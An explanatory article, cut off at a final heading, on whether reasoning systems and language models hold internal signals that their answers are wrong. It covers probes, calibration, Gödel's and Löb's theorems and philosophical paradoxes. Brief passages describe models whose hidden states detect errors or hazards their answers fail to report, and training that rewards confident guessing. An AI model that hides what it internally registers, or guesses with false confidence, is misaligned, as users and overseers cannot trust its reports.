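# Whether automated reasoners have internal signals that their own conclusions are wrong

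## What would count as a sign of error inside a reasoning system

An automated reasoner is a machine or program that draws conclusions from inputs and stored information, using logic, calculation or a trained network. Examples include theorem provers, flight computers and language models (the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude). A conclusion is anything the reasoner outputs or acts on as true, such as a theorem or an airspeed. An error is a false conclusion. A reasoner can make an error without visibly breaking down, because a false conclusion may not contradict anything else in the system. Logicians, engineers and machine-learning researchers have all asked whether something inside the reasoner still differs between false conclusions and true ones.

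A reasoning system that detects its own error can stop or hand the case to a person. Otherwise, it will act on the false conclusion exactly as it would on a true one. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls an error detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if it is present without one. The paper uses "error" more broadly than "false conclusion", to cover any part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. It calls a failure that comes with a warning a signaled failure, and a warning without a failure a false alarm. It also describes fail-stop systems, which fail, to an acceptable extent, only by halting. For a reasoning system to fail this way, something must catch a false conclusion before it leaves the system.

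### One wrong answer, four inner situations

A user asks an automated reasoner for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". The capital is Canberra. The user sees a single word, but at least four different inner situations could lie behind it:

- The contradiction case. The system also stores "Canberra is the capital of Australia", along with the rule that Australia has only one capital. A program that compared these statements with the answer would find a clash.
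- The doubt case. When the user puts the question again and again, the system answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time.
- The rereading case. The system produces "Sydney", but when it processes the question and the finished answer together, it rates the answer as wrong.
- The silent case. Everything in the system that bears on the question supports "Sydney". Perhaps the mistake was already in the data from which it learned.

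A contradiction proves that some statement is false but not which one, and the stored sentence about Canberra might have been the error. Doubt is weaker evidence. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces a real example in which a model that had to name the capital of Greece wavers between Athens and Thessaloniki and settles on Thessaloniki, but the same wavering could have ended on the correct answer, Athens. In the silent case, the system may be in the same condition as when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France.

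Whether a conclusion is wrong also depends on exactly what the system has concluded. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows a small model reasoning about where the Sydney Opera House is. The model lists some Australian cities, comes to Sydney, "which is the capital", and ends by placing the Opera House in the suburb of Petersham. Petersham is wrong. The remark about Sydney is false if it means the capital of Australia but true if it means the capital of the state of New South Wales, and the model's text does not settle which.

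### Internal signals and outside feedback

An internal error signal is a state inside a reasoner that occurs more often when its conclusion is false than when it is true, and that is available without the reasoner being told the right answer. A signal can meet this definition even if most of the answers that carry it are correct. Suppose a signal occurs with 30% of false answers and 10% of true ones, and the reasoner is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are false, 30 of them with the signal, and 900 are true, 90 of them with the signal. So 90 of the 120 answers with the signal are correct.

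An internal signal differs from outside feedback in that nobody supplies the answer. If the user replies "No, it's Canberra", a program fails a test, or the system looks up the answer in an atlas, the system has received new information. It may then correct itself very well, but this doesn't show what it could have detected alone.

Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. Heldmann, Rüsseler and Münte (2008), in *Internal and external information in error processing*, recorded the brain activity of 17 young adults who had to press the correct button before a deadline and then received feedback. When participants had enough information of their own to tell that they had made an error, an error-related brain wave appeared, and the redundant feedback that followed did not produce the usual feedback-related wave. *Errors and Action Monitoring* cites an experiment in which people corrected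 their errors after 179 milliseconds on average.

They can also notice an error without knowing the right answer. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, the experimenters masked the symbol to which participants had to respond, so participants could not know the correct response. Most still reliably noticed when they had wrongly responded to the distracting symbols beside it. Similarly, a machine in the rereading case could be able to reject "Sydney" without being able to come up with "Canberra".

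### Existence, use and report

The phrase "the model knows" tends to conflate three separate questions: whether information about an error exists in a system, whether the system uses it, and whether the system reports it.

In the Sydney example, information about the error exists if someone with full access to the system's internal state could tell, better than chance, that the answer is false. The system uses that information if it changes what the system does, for instance by making it switch to "Canberra" or decline to answer. The system reports the information if its output warns the user. These three do not always occur together. A state that marks the answer as doubtful may have no effect on any later step. A system may replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" without telling the user. A disclaimer that the manufacturer attaches to every answer warns the user, but it isn't based on any information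 about whether that particular answer is wrong.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) defines "knows" and "expresses" in measurable terms. In that paper, a model "knows" whether a claim is valid to the degree that a simple classifier can predict validity from the model's internal state, and "expresses" it to the degree that validity can be predicted from the model's answer. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from memory research between available and accessible words. A word is available but not accessible to a model if the model cannot produce it on demand, but recognises it and produces it after a small hint, such as its first letter.

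Research on humans also distinguishes having an error signal from being able to report the error. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* proposes that the early error wave in the brain is a precondition for awareness of an error, not the awareness itself. In machines, a gap between internal signals and reports can be dangerous. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a model whose internal state separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases almost perfectly, while its written answers caught fewer than half of the hazards.

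### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The capital of Australia is", the probabilities might be 0.6 for "Sydney" and 0.4 for "Canberra", if we ignore all other tokens.

Models commonly pick a token in one of two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives "Sydney" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so ten runs give "Sydney" about six times and "Canberra" about four. Greedily decoded text therefore doesn't show the doubt case, although the token probabilities still do.

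The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. A probability of 0.6 therefore describes how likely the text is to continue in a certain way, which may differ from the chance that the statement is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams do. OpenAI's post about the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that false guesses are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

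An answer of several tokens needs some rule for combining their probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) takes the plain average over the T tokens of the answer:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

If a model writes "Sydney" as two tokens, with a probability of 0.6 for "Syd" and 0.98 for "ney", the average is 0.79, well above the 0.6 for the token that settled the answer.

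### Hidden states and probes

Between input and output, the network represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. These numbers are its hidden states. In Gemma 3 27B, the main model that Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, each list has 5,376 numbers and there are 62 layers, which makes about 333,000 numbers for every token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the list as a shared channel to which each layer adds its results:

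new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, for example from "Australia" to the position where the city's name belongs. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Because each layer adds to a position's list of numbers, traces of earlier steps can persist there, even if no later step uses them.

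Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the model has only the question when it picks "Sydney" but has both the question and the complete answer when it processes the next token. This makes the rereading case possible. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the signal used to choose an answer cannot also detect errors in it. Under greedy decoding the chosen answer is by definition the most probable one, so the signal that chose it can never favour a different answer, whereas an evaluation of the finished answer can. They compare the two to recall and recognition in human memory, where a person who cannot recall a fact may still recognise a wrong version of it. Their conclusion that the choosing signal leaves no basis for detecting errors is perhaps too strong, since a winning probability of 0.6 gives some warning of error and 0.99 does not. But that warning cannot amount to a rejection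 of the answer, as the later evaluation can.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as correctness, from hidden states. The researcher collects perhaps 5,000 answers, marks each as right or wrong against a key, and saves the hidden state behind each. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds the products. For a toy state of three numbers (0.9, 0.3 and 0.2) and weights of 2, −1 and 1, the sum is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7, which a standard formula converts into a probability of about 0.85 that the answer is wrong. The researcher trains the probe by finding weights that fit the marked answers, then tests it on answers not used in training. Only these two stages require the key. The probe can then assess new answers without it, so a state it flags can count as an internal error signal.

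*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe measures whether information is available in a model, not whether the model uses it. Even availability needs checking, because a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and a very flexible probe may fit noise. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels. If accuracy is 90% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, the probe's selectivity is 30 points. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the hidden state. They can erase the component that the probe reads, or copy that component in from another run, and see whether the output changes. A change is evidence that the model uses the information. If erasing the component changes nothing, the result is only weak evidence against use, since the network may hold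 the same information elsewhere.

A hidden state may indicate that a question is hard but contain nothing about the particular answer, which is why Xia and colleagues caution that a readable signal is not yet self-knowledge. Such an indication still meets the definition of an internal error signal, because errors are more common on hard questions, but it would imply the same chance of error for "Canberra" as for "Sydney". *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

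### Calibration and AUROC

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its answer being right, or that an observer infers from its outputs. It is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right, and if only 60 are, the system is overconfident by 20 points. Expected calibration error averages these gaps over all levels of confidence. If the system also gives 100 answers with 50% confidence and 50 are right, the gap at that level is zero and the expected calibration error is 10 points.

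A system can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. For example, a system that assigns 75% confidence to every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that second ability. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For an error detector, the positive cases are the wrong answers. Suppose two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three right answers have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

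AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. A model can have an AUROC of 1 and still give useless answers. For example, a model might judge claims of the form "this city is the capital" and answer YES whenever an internal score is above 0. If true claims score around 5 and false ones around 3, the order is perfect, but the model answers YES to everything. Villuri and colleagues call this miscalibration, and moving the threshold from 0 to 4 would fix it. They distinguish it from concealment, where the score behind the answer does not separate true claims from false ones but a probe on the hidden states does. If the probe fails too, they call it absence. The silent Sydney case is an example of absence, and neither a new threshold nor a linear probe would detect it.

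## Can a reasoner know that its own conclusion is false?

A system can hold a false conclusion without containing any contradiction. Suppose a flight computer stores three statements:

- The tank contains 400 litres of fuel.
- The engine burns 50 litres an hour.
- The aircraft can fly for 8 hours.

These fit together, since 400 ÷ 50 = 8. But the fuel gauge has stuck and the tank contains only 200 litres, so two of the three statements are false and the engine will stop after 4 hours. The computer cannot find the mistake by comparing the statements with one another, because all three would be true if the tank contained 400 litres. A set of statements is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, which is a much weaker property than truth. Even in mathematics, a consistent theory can prove false statements, as the next section explains.

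Now suppose the computer also stores a log entry that the ground crew put 200 litres into an empty tank just before take-off. This contradicts the gauge reading but, as with "Sydney" and "Canberra", the contradiction doesn't show which statement is false. The computer can restore consistency by deleting the log entry, or by deleting the gauge reading and the flight time it calculated from it. A program that always ranks instrument readings above log entries would restore consistency by deleting the true statement and keeping the false one.

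### Absent and undetected contradictions

A program that reports no contradiction may have missed one. *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic* (Hewitt, 2008) describes how a large software system's code, its documentation and the accounts of how people will use it come to conflict, because different groups write them and keep changing them. Hewitt estimates that the economy depends on systems with tens of thousands of known inconsistencies and tens of thousands more that nobody has located.

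A contradiction can be hard to see even in a handful of sentences. Hewitt turns the plot of Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, about a wartime airman named Yossarian, into a set of rules that include these:

- Anyone who is sane must fly.
- Anyone who must fly does fly.
- Anyone who flies is crazy.
- Anyone who is crazy does not have to fly.
- Anyone who neither has to fly nor flies is sane.
- Yossarian is sane.

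No two of these statements contradict each other, but together they lead to a contradiction. Yossarian is sane, so he must fly, and so he does. Flying makes him crazy, so he does not have to fly. A program has to chain four rules before it finds that he both must fly and does not have to.

The same rules also imply that the moon flies an aircraft. The moon does not have to fly. If it also did not fly, it would be sane and would therefore have to fly, which is a contradiction. If we remove Yossarian, the remaining rules are consistent, and they still imply that the moon flies.

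A program could check every combination in a short list like this one. But as Hewitt notes, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical theory, whether it contains a contradiction. A program can list a theory's consequences one after another, and it will eventually reach a contradiction if there is one. If it has found none after a million steps, though, the next step may still produce one.

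Turing attended the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics in 1939, and the two argued about hidden contradictions. They discussed the liar paradox, in which a man says "I am lying". It follows that he is not lying, and therefore that he is. *Wittgenstein Vs Turing* (Reda, 2013) reproduces the exchange. Turing was puzzled because "one usually uses a contradiction as a criterion for having done something wrong", but he could not find the mistake in this case. Wittgenstein replied that nobody had made one.

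Turing also worried that hidden contradictions could bring down a bridge. Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, illustrates this with engineers who make a very long calculation and don't notice that one line gives 12 × 12 = 144 while a distant line gives something equivalent to 12 × 12 ≠ 144. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the engineers could derive any number for the strength of a girder. On Matthíasson's reading, Wittgenstein answered that if the bridge falls, either the engineers miscalculated or their mathematics did not fit what it was meant to describe, and either failure can occur without a contradiction.

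Turing's criterion is right that a contradiction among statements that are meant to be true shows an error. But the absence of a contradiction doesn't show that the reasoning is correct. Wittgenstein's answer explains why, since a bridge can also fall when a flawless calculation uses the wrong figure for the strength of the steel.

### The argument from contradiction

A contradiction shows that something is wrong somewhere. But a reasoner cannot know that a particular conclusion of its own is false while it still holds that conclusion and contains no contradiction. To see why, let p be any conclusion, such as "The tank contains 400 litres".

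1. To conclude p is to hold p, that is, to treat p as true.
2. To know that p is false is to hold not-p.
3. A reasoner that holds both p and not-p contains a contradiction.
4. Therefore, a reasoner that contains no contradiction cannot know that p is false while it still concludes p.

The same contradiction arises if the reasoner merely believes, rather than knows, that p is false. The argument does not depend on any weakness in the reasoner, so it applies to a perfect logician as well as to a simple calculator.

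A reasoner can discover that its own conclusion is false, but it can't go on holding that conclusion once it has. Suppose the flight computer concludes at noon that the tank contains 400 litres. At 12:05 it reads the log, works out that the gauge has stuck and changes its conclusion to 200. It now knows that its noon conclusion was false, and there is no contradiction, because it no longer holds that conclusion.

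The argument also allows for internal error signals, since a reasoner can have a warning that its answer may be wrong without concluding that it is wrong.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". McGinn explains in *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox* that both halves may be true of me at once, yet it is absurd for me to say them together. Wittgenstein heard Moore present the puzzle in 1944, and then wrote to him that we have to rule out such an assertion just as we rule out a contradiction. *Moore's Paradox*, a page of the website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language, quotes the letter.

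Unlike an ordinary contradiction, though, it can be true. When the gauge sticks, a mechanic beside the aircraft can truthfully say, "The tank contains 200 litres, but the computer doesn't believe it." Only the computer can't assert this about itself, at least while it holds the false belief. It could even store every fact the mechanic reasoned from, but once it drew the same conclusion, it would have to revise that belief.

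Wittgenstein made a similar point about an imaginary verb meaning "to believe falsely", which he said "would not have any significant first person, present indicative". The online essay *Wittgenstein was wrong* quotes this remark in order to dispute it. If the verb is "misbelieve", then "She misbelieves that the tank is full" and "Yesterday I misbelieved that the tank was full" both make sense. "I misbelieve that the tank is full" does not, because a speaker who calls the belief false has already given it up.

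### Where the premises can fail

*Wittgenstein was wrong* objects that people don't always stop believing something once they judge it false. People who seek therapy for a fear of spiders want it because they judge that spiders are harmless, and they need it because something in them still treats spiders as dangerous. A reader's reply to the essay adds optical illusions, such as a square on a board that still looks darker than another after the viewer has learned the trick. This example is weaker, because a viewer who would bet against the square's being darker has arguably stopped believing that it is. The phobia is harder to dismiss because the fear still controls what the person does.

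Machines can be divided in the same way. The flight program may hold "400 litres" while a maintenance database on the same aircraft holds "200 litres", with no process that compares them. The flight program alone is consistent but lacks the information that it is wrong, while the aircraft as a whole has that information but contains a contradiction. The argument's conclusion still holds whichever we count as the reasoner, because it covers only reasoners without contradictions. But a divided system can store a false conclusion and the information that it is false for years, as long as its parts do not communicate.

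The premise that concluding p means believing p fails for anyone who says things they don't believe. Liars can know that their statements are false without contradiction because they never believed them. Something similar may happen when a language model's output conflicts with information in its hidden states, a possibility examined in a later section.

In a more ordinary case, a reasoner gives a best guess that it believes is probably false. The same essay imagines someone who predicts that the temperature a year from today will equal today's, with a standard deviation of 7°C. If the possible errors follow a bell curve, the forecast has only about a 6% chance of being right to the nearest degree. The forecaster is about 94% sure that the number is wrong, even though it is the best single number to give. Likewise, a program that must always answer may choose an answer to which it assigns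 a 20% probability because every alternative is less likely. If its probabilities are calibrated, it assigns an 80% chance to its answer being false. The program does not contradict itself, because it treats the answer only as a guess. But if it prints the answer without a probability, a user will read it as a plain statement.

The premise that knowing p to be false means holding not-p also has an exception. Suppose a medical program concluded in case 17 that two drugs are safe together, and it still holds this. An inspector tells it that its conclusion in case 17 was wrong, but the program kept no record of which conclusion belongs to which case. It knows that one of its conclusions is false and can still hold that conclusion without contradiction. The contradiction appears only when it finds the record and learns that "the conclusion in case 17" and "these two drugs are safe together" are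 the same statement.

Failing to recognise that it wrote a conclusion would not help the program in the same way. Suppose it reads "these two drugs are safe together" in a report under someone else's name, and judges the sentence to be false. If it still holds that the drugs are safe together, it contradicts itself, whoever wrote the sentence. The argument therefore holds only if the reasoner identifies its conclusion by what it states. In that case, a consistent reasoner cannot conclude p while knowing that p is false. It can know that its conclusion is false if it identifies the conclusion in some other way, such as by a case number.

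### The preface paradox

A reasoner can also know that it is wrong somewhere without being able to pick out the mistake. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, considers an author who has checked every statement in a new book and believes each one. Readers found mistakes in all of the author's earlier books, so the author writes in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. Real authors do this, and Makinson quotes a 1952 mathematics textbook whose author takes responsibility in the preface for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

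Probabilities show how strong the author's reasons can be. Suppose a reasoner has drawn 1,000 independent conclusions and each has a 99% chance of being true. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The chance that all 1,000 are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. The reasoner can therefore be 99.996% sure that it has made at least one error, which is surer than it is of any single conclusion. Even with 69 such conclusions, an error somewhere is already slightly more likely than not.

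The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all 1,000 conclusions instead rest on the same gauge, there might be a 1% chance that the gauge is wrong and makes them all false. The expected number of errors is still 10, but the chance that every conclusion is true is now 99%, because the errors occur all together or not at all.

If the author holds every statement outright, the beliefs do contradict one another. Call the statements in the book s₁ to sₙ. The preface adds that not all of them are true:

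not-(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ)

The body of the book implies that all its statements are true, and the preface denies this. Makinson tentatively answers that each of the author's beliefs is rational by itself but the whole set is not. As he admits, this has the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to make the set rational, although nothing is wrong with any of them individually. It also doesn't help the author choose which ones to change. Deleting the preface would restore consistency, but it would remove the statement most likely to be true.

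A reasoner that stores probabilities avoids the problem because it can consistently assign 99% to each statement and 0.004% to all of them being true. The contradiction arises only if it rounds each 99% up to plain belief and then joins the beliefs with "and". Some philosophers instead reject the joining step, arguing that someone may rationally believe each of two statements without being entitled to believe that both are true.

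Knowing that about 10 of 1,000 conclusions are wrong is useful even if the reasoner can't find the errors. A hospital or an airline can use that estimate to decide roughly how much checking to pay for, but not to decide what to do about any particular conclusion, which still has a 99% chance of being true.

### Evidence of bad reasoning

Some evidence casts doubt on a particular conclusion without showing that it is false. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a hospital doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor becomes less confident in the diagnosis and decides to recheck it. The nurse's report is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the subject of the reasoning, which here is the patient's illness.

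The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who wants to know whether her small unpressurised aircraft has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges, dials and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99, and she calculates, correctly, that she has enough. She then notices that she is flying high enough to be at serious risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time. Under one proposed rule, her confidence should match the reliability she would have expected of herself in these conditions, so it should fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

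At 0.5 confidence, Aisha no longer believes that the fuel is sufficient, but she doesn't believe that it is insufficient either, so the argument from contradiction does not apply to her. Her altitude would have cast the same doubt on the opposite answer, like a hidden state that indicates only that a question is hard. A colleague on the ground who read the same dials could remain 99% confident, because Aisha's altitude does not affect the colleague's brain.

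An altitude reading of this kind can count as an internal error signal, and a machine could have similar signals, such as a sensor reading that shows its processor is overheating.

Christensen uses a simple puzzle to show how strange such evidence is. Someone works out that if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then Ferdinand is not a bull. They then learn that the experimenters had laced the coffee with a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time without noticing. Christensen thinks that the solver should become much less confident, even if they happen to be among the 20% who are immune. The premises still guarantee the answer, but the solver has to set aside, or "bracket", the reasoning that led to it.

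Without bracketing, the solver could argue, "My answer is correct, the drug makes people answer incorrectly, so I must be immune." Someone who had got the puzzle wrong could make the same argument just as confidently. Videos show earlier subjects who had taken the drug expressing extreme confidence in absurd answers.

### How wrong a reasoner can think it is

Pilots at Aisha's altitude are right half the time, whereas drugged subjects are wrong most of the time. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to give false answers. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably believe they are about a subject.

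On a yes-or-no question, a coherent reasoner that gives whichever answer it considers likelier can't also believe that its answer is probably wrong. If it assigns probability x to "yes", its estimated chance of error is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is at most 50%. If it learns that its "yes" has an 80% chance of being wrong, it should switch to "no" rather than keep "yes" with a warning attached, and its estimated chance of error falls to 20%. With four possible answers, the estimated chance of error can be as high as 75%, because the likeliest answer always has a probability of at least 25%.

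Switching to the opposite conclusion does not always give a reasoner a stable belief. Christensen imagines a device that makes people believe that their brain is in a certain state, S, if and only if it is not. A neurologist who has watched the device work on many others now has it on her own head. If she believes that she is in S, she can infer that she is not, but if she then gives up that belief, she can infer that she is. Christensen leaves open what she should believe.

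Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, attributes to Egan and Elga the thesis that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert, and rejects it for "agents like us". Bommarito gives examples in which this belief makes real people more rational. The two positions may be closer than they look, because a person can know that their hunches about the stock market are usually wrong and keep having them without holding any of them as a conclusion.

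### Whether a correct reasoner should give way

Aisha's calculation was right, and philosophers disagree about whether she should have lost confidence in it. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues that a belief can remain rational even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it is irrational. Her example is a mountaineer in the Himalayas who has to descend by rope. The mountaineer checks the anchor, the length of the drop and the threading of the rope several times, then learns of a serious risk of hypoxia.

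Her argument begins with a conflict between two attractive rules. Suppose that Aisha's readings logically guarantee that she has enough fuel. The altitude adds to her evidence without removing any, so her evidence still guarantees it. One rule is that we should believe whatever our evidence guarantees, so Aisha should believe that she has enough fuel. The other is that we should suspend judgement when we have strong evidence that we are impaired, so she shouldn't believe it.

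Lasonen-Aarnio objects that if the rules are ranked so that evidence of impairment wins, Aisha could still get evidence that she is misapplying the ranking. She would then need a further rule for that situation, and so on without end. The only way to stop is to declare that some rule stands whatever evidence of error comes in. But if one rule can be immune in this way, it is unclear why the original rule about following one's evidence could not be.

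On this view, Aisha may rationally believe that she has enough fuel and that her reasoning was probably faulty. These beliefs are consistent because faulty reasoning can reach a true conclusion. Her state is close to the one that the argument from contradiction rules out, but she doubts her reasoning, not her conclusion.

The usual objection is that this combination allows absurd inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Sophie Horowitz. Suppose Aisha is in this situation on twenty flights. Each time she does the calculation, accepts the result, and notes that it matches what she now believes to be true. She ends up with a perfect record and concludes that altitude never affected her. But she would have the same record if all twenty answers were wrong. Similarly, a program that checks its answers against themselves will score 100% whether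 or not they are correct.

Others think that the conflict between the rules is less serious than Lasonen-Aarnio believes, or that we can accept it. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument does not apply to every theory on which evidence of bad reasoning can undermine a belief. Christensen accepts that a reasoner who sets aside good reasons falls short of an ideal, but thinks that lowering one's confidence is still the rational response.

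The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. Lasonen-Aarnio grants that people who ignore evidence of their own impairment can be criticized for having a disposition that is bad for getting at the truth. The designer of an automated reasoner has to choose a disposition, because the same program will run in good conditions and bad. Suppose 1,000 pilots in Aisha's position all conclude that they have enough fuel. Half of them are wrong, and none can tell which half they are in from how clear their reasoning feels. If they all carry on across the Pacific, 500 will run out of fuel, whereas if they all turn back, the other 500 will give up a flight they could have completed safely.

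## What a reasoner can prove about its own reliability

Aisha could tell from her altitude that her reasoning might be faulty. A program that proves theorems could go further and try to prove that its own reasoning never leads to a false conclusion. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a theorem which implies that a large class of such programs cannot prove even the weaker claim that their reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Logicians and computer scientists have since found several related limits. These limits all concern guarantees that cover a whole range of conclusions at once, so a program can still check that 12 × 12 = 144 or go through a particular proof line by line.

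### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's theorem is about theories, where a theory is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition and multiplication.

A theory about numbers can also describe its own proofs. A proof is a string of symbols, and we can give every string its own code number. Whether a particular number is the code of a PA proof of "0 = 1" is then a matter of calculation. Because PA proves that 0 ≠ 1, it contains a contradiction exactly if such a number exists. The consistency of PA is therefore itself a statement about numbers, which logicians write as Con(PA):

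Con(PA): no number is the code of a proof in PA of "0 = 1"

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a theory cannot prove its own consistency, expressed in this way, if it meets three conditions:

- It is consistent.
- A computer program could list its axioms.
- It contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, as PA does.

Each condition matters. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. The set of all true statements about whole numbers contains the statement of its own consistency, to the extent that the statement can be expressed there, but no program could list that set. The logician Dan Willard has studied weak, consistent systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency but lack multiplication as a full operation.

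The theorem gives no reason to doubt PA. ZFC, the set theory usually used as the foundation of mathematics, proves Con(PA). But ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so anyone who relies on this proof is trusting a stronger theory to justify a weaker one. A proof of Con(PA) in PA would have been poor evidence, since an inconsistent PA would prove it too.

### A theory that wrongly proves itself inconsistent

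Consistency also falls short of truth, as the stuck fuel gauge showed. Gödel's theorem gives a purely mathematical example. Let T be the theory that consists of PA and one extra axiom, "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the extra axiom is false. But T contains no contradiction:

1. Suppose that T did contain a contradiction.
2. The axioms of PA would then contradict "PA is inconsistent", so PA alone would prove that PA is consistent.
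3. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove this. T is therefore consistent.

A program that reasoned in T could search forever without finding a contradiction, even though one of its axioms is false.

T also proves that T itself is inconsistent. T includes all the axioms of PA, so any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in T, and T can prove this. Since T has the axiom that PA contains a contradiction, it proves that T contains one too. This is a false signal of error, because T is in fact consistent.

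When a theory proves its own inconsistency, an observer can still conclude that the theory is unsound, meaning that it proves at least one false statement. If the theory is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including the false ones. If it is consistent, then the statement it proved about its own inconsistency is false.

The finer fault in T is called ω-inconsistency (read "omega-inconsistency"). A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property, while also proving of each particular number that it lacks that property. By simple calculation, T proves that 0 is not the code of a PA proof of "0 = 1", that 1 is not, and so on for every particular number. It also proves that some number is the code of such a proof. This doesn't produce an ordinary contradiction, because T never proves that any particular number is the code. A checker that had examined the first million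 numbers would have confirmed a million true statements, but could not rule out that the next number was the code.

Checking for ω-inconsistency would not catch every falsehood either. Adding the false axiom "PA is ω-inconsistent" to PA gives an ω-consistent theory. Unlike T, this theory doesn't falsely prove its own inconsistency, since any theory that did so would be ω-inconsistent.

### Löb's theorem

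Gödel's theorem has a close relative that matters for any machine that acts on proofs. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine M that reasons in a system S and may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A. To save work, M builds an assistant that also reasons in S. The assistant reports that it has proved A. In this puzzle, which Weaver adapts from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, M still cannot act. It knows that A is provable in S, but to conclude A it would need the principle

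if S proves A, then A.

Löb's theorem states that S can prove this principle for a given A only if it can prove A itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. Add "not A" to S as an axiom, and call the new system S′. In S′ it follows that S does not prove A.
3. If S does not prove A, then S together with "not A" is consistent, because a contradiction between them would amount to a proof of A. S′ can reproduce this argument, so it proves that S′ is consistent.
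4. By Gödel's theorem, S′ must then be inconsistent.
5. So "not A" contradicts S, which means that S proves A.

M therefore has to get the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it already knows what the result will be. The same is true of its own future work. M may be able to show briefly that a proof of A exists, even when the proof of A is too long for any computer to write out.

Weaver points out that programming M to act whenever it has proved either A or "S proves A" doesn't cover every case. Suppose M proves the single statement "either A is true, or S proves A" but can't establish which possibility holds. Either one ought to permit the action, but M has proved neither A nor "S proves A".

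S can also prove that, for every number n, it can prove "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in S". Either n is not such a code, and a calculation confirms this, or n is one, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S cannot prove that no number is such a code, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

Löb's theorem applies to systems that never make mistakes as well as to faulty ones, so M's difficulty is not evidence that S is unreliable. Under the theorem, M can still accept any proof it has checked.

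### A weaker form of self-trust

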